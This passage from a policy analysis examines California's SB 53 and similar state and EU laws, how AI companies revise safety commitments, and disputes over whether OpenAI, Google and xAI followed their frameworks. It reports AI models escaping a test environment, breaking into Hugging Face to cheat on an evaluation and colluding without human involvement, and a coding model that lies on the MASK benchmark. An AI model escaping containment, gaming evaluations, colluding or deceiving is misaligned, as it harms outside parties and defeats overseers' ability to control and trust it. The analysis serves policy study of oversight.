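Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) gave the fullest account of the reasoning a year after SB 53 passed, in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the act. They begin with the evidence dilemma, the choice between regulating too early and too late. Much of the expertise needed to write good rules is inside the companies, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check whether the companies' statements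 are true. Lawmakers can use the evidence that accumulates to write better rules later. On this view SB 53 is partly a way of finding out what to regulate, and Singer and colleagues say plainly that the act should not be the final law on the subject.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on that report and now works at OpenAI, has made a related case against detailed technical rules. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules triggered by a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, may soon be out of date. Letting a regulator revise the criteria might not help, because choosing new ones is hard too. They suggested instead regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, as American law often does in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Such a rule can cover how a company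 manages danger in general, without naming a test that next year's models will make useless.

SB 53 follows this advice only partly. The framework duty and the revenue test apply to the company, but the 10²⁶ threshold is the kind of model characteristic Ball and Ramakrishnan distrust.

Some people who are generally wary of regulation also support this approach. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

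The case for trusting companies is strongest where experts don't know which safeguard works best. It is weaker for basic precautions, such as finishing tests for dangerous capabilities before release, which a legislature could require without choosing the tests. California's lawmakers also gave less attention to verification than to trust. They removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, and no agency has the job of approving or grading frameworks. Verification depends largely on incident reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that the state will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. In their view, California also still has to work out how detailed a framework should be as it implements the act.

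Some contributors to their report have since taken jobs that give them a stake in the answer. Besides Ball's move to OpenAI, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under the act.

### How New York, Illinois and the EU differ

New York's original RAISE Act defined large developers by computing power. The amendment replaced that with California's $500 million revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The ten subjects a framework must cover are also the same as California's. But the New York State Assembly's version of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe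 how the company "approaches" each one.

Those two words could matter a good deal, because a New York official can object that a framework promising outside testing "as appropriate" is not a detailed description. A California official would find that objection harder to make. New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the act. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, including having companies send it their frameworks, so New York can respond to vague frameworks without new legislation. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power over frameworks.

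A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its major owners and people the state can contact, and the company must renew it every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see who has to comply, at least among companies that admit they are covered.

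The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* stays closer to California's wording. It requires a company to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects, and it sets the same 30-day limit for publishing changes. Most of its additions make companies' work easier to check. The independent auditors it requires will have access to the unredacted documents. Companies must also publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let researchers compare many models without copying figures from PDFs by hand.

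The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test. The Code of Practice specifies the content of a framework in more detail than any of the three states' laws. A signatory must define tiers of risk, decide for itself which risks it would accept, explain why, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

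| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who needs one | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Code signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
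| Content | Approach to ten subjects | Ten subjects "in detail" | Approach to ten subjects | Risk tiers, acceptance criteria and safeguards |
| Who sees it | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions; auditors see everything | The regulator sees everything; the public may see a summary |
| After a material change | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Send the new version to the regulator within five business days |
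| Text | California Legislature | New York State Assembly | Illinois General Assembly | Code of Practice, safety and security chapter |

The biggest difference between Europe and the states is who reads the framework. A signatory to the Code gives the full, unredacted document to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The signatory has to publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A specialist regulator that can see everything and ask questions may well catch more than the public can. But journalists, researchers and rival companies cannot check whether a company keeps promises they have never seen. American companies have to publish their frameworks under California law anyway, but a European developer that the American laws don't cover might never publish more than a summary.

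The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. The later Illinois start date gives companies little relief, because a company that needs an Illinois framework in 2028 will normally have had a California one for some time. OpenAI has endorsed reaching a national standard through state laws, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In June 2026 two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, circulated a draft that would turn the three-state model into federal law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

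A flaw in California's text is therefore likely to turn up elsewhere. One of them concerns what happens before a model is finished.

### Harm during training and testing

In July 2026, two unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reported that the models had worked together through message boards, without human involvement.

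SB 53 deals only indirectly with the training and testing of a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's "development", but none of the ten subjects mentions monitoring a model during either. Item 4 concerns the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, which usually comes later. Item 7 covers protecting a model's weights from people, not stopping a model from attacking someone else's computers. The best fit is item 10, on internal use and models that get around oversight. An official could argue that testing a model is a form of internal use, but the act doesn't define the term, so a company could argue the opposite.

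The framework may also not have to cover a model that is still being trained. A company is covered as soon as it starts a sufficiently large training run, but its framework only has to apply to frontier models, and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model halfway through the run may not meet that definition yet.

SB 53 only requires a framework to address catastrophic risks, so a company could follow its framework and still have no plan for a model that breaks into another firm's systems but does far less damage than the act's definition requires. The public transparency report is due only at deployment, so people outside the company may hear nothing official about a model during the months when it first becomes capable of such an attack.

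On August 21, about a month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to amend the act to "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or gaining access to confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

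Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, objected to the request. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI already has the staff and monitoring technology that newer rivals would have to pay for. OpenAI's own statements lend support to this objection. It said its new safeguards had taken substantial engineering work and computing power, and had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In a 2025 letter to Newsom arguing for fewer state requirements, it had warned that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

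The strength of the objection depends on who would have to comply. If the new duty applied only to large frontier developers, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt. Companies just above that threshold would have the most to lose, because they would face much the same engineering problem as OpenAI with far less money. If California extended the duty to every frontier developer, it would affect some start-ups, but only those able to pay for one of the largest training runs in the world. Kimura was partly concerned that the rules would eventually spread to more companies, and lawmakers could guard against that by keeping the revenue test.

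OpenAI may well benefit from the change, but its motive doesn't tell us whether the change is a good idea. Kimura himself accepted that the safeguards might both give OpenAI an advantage and be necessary. The break-in is better evidence than either side's arguments, because it shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer deploys it.

The proposal would, however, depart from the design of the act. SB 53 requires companies to describe their own approach and then follow it, while OpenAI asked the state to require particular safeguards. California could close much of the gap by adding an eleventh subject for frameworks to cover, the management of risks during training and testing, and lowering the threshold of harm for that subject to include break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Each company would then choose its own form of monitoring and have to carry it out. That would cost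 small developers less than a uniform requirement, but it would let a careless company promise very little about the stage at which OpenAI's models escaped.

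## When a company weakens its own commitments

SB 53 lets a company rewrite its safety framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore avoid the risk of a penalty for breaking an inconvenient promise by rewriting the promise first.

Suppose keeping a promise would cost a company $100 million in delayed sales. Breaking it would bring an expected penalty of $150 million, and rewriting it would cost $20 million in bad publicity and lost staff. The company will rewrite it. It will do the same even if lawmakers make the penalty ten times larger, because rewriting the promise avoids the penalty. In this example, the company will keep its promise only if doing so costs less than $20 million.

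Penalties can also change what a company promises. A precise commitment earns trust from customers, employees and officials, but it exposes the company to penalties once the law makes it binding. A company can get most of that trust with little risk of penalties by putting its precise commitments in a voluntary policy and writing a vaguer document for the law. Anthropic, which had made some of the industry's strongest safety commitments, has two such documents. In February 2026 it removed its best-known commitment, a promise to pause, from the voluntary policy.

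### What Anthropic had promised

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes this wording in a long account of the controversy after its removal.

By version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic had specified what it would do if a model needed the safeguards of the third AI safety level before they were ready. The company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it had no adequate ones, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also monitor new models during pretraining, the first main stage of training. If one became as capable as the model that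 needed level 3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that a footnote in the policy contained an escape clause that had widened over time. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

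Anthropic had relaxed smaller commitments too. In version 2.2, it narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees who can request access to the systems that process model weights. It argued that models at that level did not warrant such protection. It made the change in the same month it first put the level 3 safeguards into effect.

### What version 3.0 changed

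Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It explained that the old policy had committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

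When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it gave some more specific reasons, one of which was that its tests no longer produced clear results. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards. The research institute RAND had judged the highest of its own security levels for model weights "currently not possible".

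| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Halting work | Pause training or withdraw a model if the necessary safeguards aren't ready | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all close competitors have strong safety measures that it cannot yet match |
| Safeguards already in use | Level 3 for models that need it | Maintain or improve them |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Level 4 or higher, largely undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry |
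| Public reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model comes out | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Outside review | Yearly check that Anthropic followed its main procedures | The same check, plus review of some Risk Reports |
| Changes to the policy | Board approval, and publication before they take effect | Board approval, and publication by the day they take effect |

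The most demanding safeguards became recommendations. For example, Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model could compress two years of AI progress into one should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make anyone, including those backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that point is more modest and includes ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work and a published report on the results.

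Anthropic also dropped a lower threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic removed this threshold two weeks after announcing that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it.

The new Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model that it thinks adds significant risk. Anthropic must explain in each report why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company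 that explained such decisions in a structured way.

Anthropic still writes the reports itself. It must submit a report to outside reviewers only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, and people inside Anthropic or its Trust decide whether both conditions hold. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026), which makes the arrangement somewhat more independent.

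The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, and that it can change. By April 2, less than six weeks after version 3.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic had met two of these goals by launching a set of security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones. By July 8, 2026, the policy had reached version 3.4 and kept the same main parts.

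### The separate document for California

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the governor signed it (Anthropic, 2025). On December 19 the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. It was the first major AI company to set out such plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework describes the company's risk tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response. Anthropic explained that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

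The Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracked xAI's missed deadline, objected to this division. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher described the compliance framework as "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. SB 53's framework duty therefore made only Anthropic's less detailed promises legally binding.

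We would expect this if legal force leads companies to promise less, but there is also a more innocent explanation. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as threats to human existence, which are far graver than the harms SB 53 covers. That difference could explain why Anthropic wanted two documents, but not why the one with legal force would lack binding safeguards.

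Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their safety practices "quietly" as competition intensified. Two months later, it publicly abandoned its promise to pause. SB 53 would have allowed this even if the whole Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legally required framework, because the company published the new version immediately and explained its reasons at length. The main difference would have been that California's attorney general could have enforced the promise between January 1 and February 24.

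### Whether the change was justified

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite at Anthropic. He had earlier written the Carnegie Endowment piece on if-then commitments, which suggested that companies include escape clauses. Karnofsky argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little, because some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity, and that without convincing evidence of danger, Anthropic would also look alarmist. He thought a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but did not trust anyone to define those circumstances in advance.

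Karnofsky also argued that the old policy discouraged honest assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down at great cost. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky felt this created enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

This second argument also matters for legislation, because a legal penalty would add to the pressure on a company to conclude that its model is below the threshold. Karnofsky's solution was to remove the automatic consequence of crossing the threshold. Another would be to have someone outside the company decide whether the model has crossed it.

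Many critics accept that the old promise was unworkable but object to how Anthropic had used it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated what the conditions were, and that he had not claimed they would never change.

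*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes another employee, Drake Thomas. He supports the new policy but conceded that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 reflects. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that Anthropic had used that impression to recruit people worried about safety, dismiss critics, and promote voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation, because Anthropic had hoped that a successful trial would persuade governments to turn such commitments into law. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, a promise that a company can rewrite may do harm even while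 the company keeps it, by making a binding rule seem unnecessary.

Williams and Freund, who had already considered a pause unlikely, disliked the new policy at first but grew more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it on paper and planned to use the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They preferred the last option because a company relying on the escape clause would have a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They would also rather see a company admit its limits than hold on to a promise it did not expect to carry out.

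They still worried that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would probably attract much less attention than a pause, which would have been a credible sign of danger. They also worried that other companies might follow Anthropic in dropping their pledges but publish nothing in return. Chris Painter of METR was similarly concerned that, without thresholds that could force a halt, danger might grow gradually, with no single moment to raise the alarm.

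The old escape clause only partly justifies the change. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards once a less careful rival had reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to reach such a threshold without the recommended safeguards, unless it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic was right to tell people that it no longer intended to keep the promise, but the new terms are weaker than the old ones, even counting the old exception.

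In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy did not require it. But people outside the company cannot plan on a pause that it has not promised.

### Setting minimum content by law

A legislature could require every safety framework to contain certain commitments, such as a specific safeguard for each capability threshold. A company could not drop these commitments by rewriting its framework, and its competitors would have to make them too. If Gallagher's description is right, such a law would have required Anthropic to add binding safeguards to its compliance framework.

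Whether such a law would have preserved the pause depends on how much it required. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the state laws that have passed mirror what companies already do, and the most ambitious bills have failed. A minimum based on industry practice in early 2026 might have included safeguards like Anthropic's level 3, which Anthropic kept anyway. That minimum would have made more difference to companies with weaker safeguards.

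Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic faced a collective action problem, it should have been pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic (2026) later moved in that direction, proposing in June 2026 that frontier developers be required to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, show how they have reduced those risks and answer to a government agency. The agency could block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Under such a law, Anthropic could still rewrite its policy, but it could not release a model that the agency had blocked.

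### Requiring notice and reasons

A stronger version of SB 53's rule on changes would require companies to give notice some months before a change, instead of explaining it afterwards. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Thomas said that drafts similar to the final text had been widely available inside the company for at least three months, so waiting for outside comment would not have required much extra work.

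Outside comment can improve a policy. After version 3.0 came out, readers pointed out unclear wording, and within six weeks Anthropic had clarified its threshold for automated AI research. With advance notice, critics could also have challenged the removal of the pause while the board was still considering it. Anthropic would probably have gone ahead, since it had strong reasons and expected criticism. But notice makes rewriting a promise more embarrassing, which matters most to companies that depend on a reputation for safety.

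### Barring companies from weakening commitments without approval

Anthropic's board approved version 3.0, so this remedy would add something only if the approval came from outside the company. A regulator would first have to decide whether a new version was weaker overall. That would have been difficult with version 3.0, which removed the promise to pause but added regular reports that cover some unreleased models. Even Williams and Freund, who study such policies, changed their minds about this version.

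If companies need permission to relax a promise, they will make fewer promises. A rule that applied only to legal frameworks would not have stopped Anthropic from removing its pause commitment, which was in its voluntary policy. A rule that also covered voluntary policies would give companies a good reason not to publish them. It could also keep bad commitments in place. Karnofsky, for example, worried that the old policy's emphasis on protecting model weights had drawn effort away from less glamorous but broader security improvements.

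A narrower rule would cause fewer of these problems. The law could forbid a company from relaxing a safeguard that one of its models already needs, unless a regulator agrees. A regulator could then have examined the May 2025 change to insider security, which came just as the level 3 safeguards were becoming necessary. The rule would probably not have prevented version 3.0, because Anthropic says none of its models had reached the higher levels when it dropped its commitments on them.

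### Making commitments bind once rivals match them

Anthropic already has a limited commitment of this kind. It applies if strong evidence shows that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay its own work until it can.

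One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from this commitment. Anthropic itself also judges the evidence, and warns that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition holds. Companies can see each other's published policies but very little of each other's internal security or unreleased models.

A regulator with access to that information could make such commitments more useful. Each company would file a promise to pause under certain conditions. The promises would become binding on all of them once the regulator certified that enough companies had filed equivalent ones. In the two-company game, A would never have to keep its promise while B was free to drop its own.

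Under such a scheme, Anthropic could have kept its pause as a conditional legal commitment instead of turning it into a recommendation. But the commitment would have had no effect in February 2026 unless competitors had joined. Karnofsky doubts they would, and a state regulator could not certify the conduct of a foreign company that refused to cooperate.

### Having an independent body write the standards

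Gallagher prefers the model used in American accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit, writes the rules that auditors use to check companies, rather than the companies themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, supervises the board. Gallagher argues that AI companies need independent standards as well as independent auditors, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the undemanding terms of its compliance framework.

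Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way this could work in AI. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private bodies to compete in developing technical methods for achieving them. This partly answers Dean Ball's objection that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to write good standards, since technical experts would write and update the standards. But many of those experts work for the AI companies or may want to, and bodies that compete for the companies' business could be tempted to offer easy standards.

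An independent standard would have changed the Anthropic case more than most of the other remedies. Anthropic could not have removed a requirement by rewriting its own policy, and its American competitors would have faced the same requirement. If outside auditors had also decided whether a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic's staff would have had less reason to feel the pressure Karnofsky described.

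The comparison with accounting works better for reporting than for the decision to pause. Accounting standards control how a company reports its losses, but they don't stop it from making them. An AI standards body could likewise begin by specifying how companies test for dangerous abilities and report the results, so that outsiders could compare Anthropic's Risk Reports with other companies'. How much risk should stop a training run is a political question as well as a technical one, and Hadfield and Clark's proposal would require the government to answer it.

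## Deciding whether a commitment was broken

Even if a company leaves its safety framework unchanged, people can dispute whether the company followed it. To win a penalty under SB 53's framework duty, California's attorney general would have to show that the company did not follow its framework. This requires applying a document the company wrote for itself, often in loose terms, to models that did not exist at the time. Four disputes from 2025 and 2026 show how hard this can be.

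### OpenAI's coding model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two capability thresholds in its framework. For High cybersecurity, a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists, among other safeguards, ones against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from escaping human control and causing severe harm on its own.

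The next column of the table describes the risk. A model that could get past OpenAI's monitoring or its isolated test environments might undermine the company's ability to track every other danger. The description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing them. The dispute is about whether those words also limit when the safeguards are due.

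OpenAI took the view that they do. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous". The wording could be read to require the safeguards for every model with High cybersecurity capability that OpenAI used internally. OpenAI had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

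In the same section of the system card, OpenAI admits that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also says it had monitored internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, and concedes that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the watchdog the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. The watchdog argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that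 the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgment about autonomy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not rule out that the model had High cybersecurity capability, so it treated the model as High as a precaution. It also could not reliably measure the model's autonomy, but it took the absence of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

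To settle the dispute, someone would first have to decide whether a High rating is enough by itself. If it isn't, the parties need an agreed test of long-range autonomy. If it is, they need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model and what "large-scale" means, since the framework doesn't define it.

### Google's update to Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The public account of this dispute comes from Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, which accused Google of breaking that promise.

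The group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had done "additional safety evaluations" that confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

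Google's first answer doesn't really address the accusation. The promise, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on what the update can do, and a company can make an old model perform much better by letting it reason for longer. Google could argue instead that the improvement was not "material" to any severe risk. A higher score on abstract puzzles doesn't show that a model has become better at helping someone build a weapon, though such a large increase is a good reason to check. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro may also exaggerate the effect of the update, since some of the gain probably came from extra reasoning, which the previous version of Deep Think also used.

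Google's second answer is better. If it ran suitable tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, and the remaining complaint is that it didn't publish the results. Google's records would show which model Deep Think used and when the company ran the extra tests. Agreeing on what counts as a material increase is harder, and Google would have to define it in advance, for example as a certain rise in scores on tests related to dangerous abilities.

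The model's identity also matters for SB 53's transparency report, which is due by the day of deployment. If Gallagher's inference is right, Google may have published its report a week late.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Unlike most frameworks, xAI's August 2025 framework defined its honesty limit as a score on a named test. As Gallagher summarizes it, xAI could not deploy a model that lies "more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark". MASK measures how often a model under pressure states something it doesn't believe. One week after publishing the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK.

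Nobody seems to dispute the score. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replied that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with such a model, because coding tools often act on their own instead of just answering questions.

xAI's position has some merit, since a test of whether a model lies in conversation may reveal little about how it writes software. But that is a reason to write an exception into the framework, and Gallagher mentions none. If the August text applied to every model, xAI broke it. An honest oversight is less plausible because xAI released the model within a week of publishing the limit, so it probably knew the model was coming. California could not have penalized the release, which came four months before SB 53 took effect.

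xAI's next disputed score shows a different weakness of numerical limits. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model would lie on exactly half of all such questions in the long run. By chance alone, about 19 runs in 20 would give scores between 47% and 53%. A single score of 49% therefore can't show that the model's true rate is below 50%, and a company that ran the test several times could report the best result. A limit that an official could enforce would need to specify the version of the test, the settings, the number of runs and a margin for error.

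### OpenAI's models and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework has a higher threshold, "Critical", and a stronger promise to go with it. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would be good enough for that level. A model can get there in either of two ways:

- by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help;
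- by devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, several safety experts argued that the models involved, OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, had crossed this line. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, thought that on "a plain reading" they reached Critical, but he saw room for doubt because it was unclear whether the incident demonstrated exploits "of all severity levels". When Nolan (2026) asked OpenAI about this for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, the company replied only that it was conducting a thorough review.

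Johnston's doubt affects only the first route to Critical. The argument over the second would be about whether the models' strategy was "novel" and their target "hardened", and the framework defines neither word. A prosecutor might find the second route easier to prove, but OpenAI's engineers could reasonably disagree with outside experts about both terms.

On July 28, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It also promised to take the results of its review to its safety bodies under the framework, and it had METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, assess the models' behavior. Ten days later, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed "previous models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but it didn't mention the prototype. The announcement was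 mainly about Astra, a model that had played no part in the incident. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and called Astra the first model the company had designated at that level. OpenAI had therefore never given the prototype a Critical rating. That doesn't mean OpenAI found that the prototype fell short of Critical, and the earlier sentence about "previous models" doesn't make clear whether OpenAI ever assessed it.

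An assessment of the prototype against both routes would settle the matter, provided it included the date on which OpenAI first had reason to think the prototype might qualify. The date matters because deactivating the prototype after the incident would not excuse OpenAI for having already developed it past the threshold. OpenAI might answer that it could not halt work on a model it didn't yet know was Critical. The framework's introduction makes the requirement for safeguards depend on whether a model "reaches" the threshold, not on whether OpenAI has noticed, but in practice somebody has to decide whether the model has reached it.

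Astra shows that even if everyone agreed on a model's rating, they could still disagree about what the company must stop doing. After the August 7 announcement, OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements but continued others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, while smaller-scale training continued. This was a substantial slowdown, but not clearly a halt. OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" Critical is not the same as reaching it, though it had treated the equivalent doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex as enough for a High rating. It could also argue that it had already specified the necessary standards, and that the promise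 requires a halt only until it does so.

Before enforcing the promise to halt, California officials would also have had to find it, or something equivalent, in a document that SB 53 covers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework remained the basis of OpenAI's approach but included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic's two documents create the same difficulty.

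The incident also revived the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had maintained that a High model needed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment if it had long-range autonomy, but not otherwise. Johnston thought the July models clearly had it. "So where are the safeguards now," he asked. OpenAI could still argue that running a model in a test is not a large-scale deployment, and there is nothing in its framework to disprove that.

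### Why the arguments are hard to end

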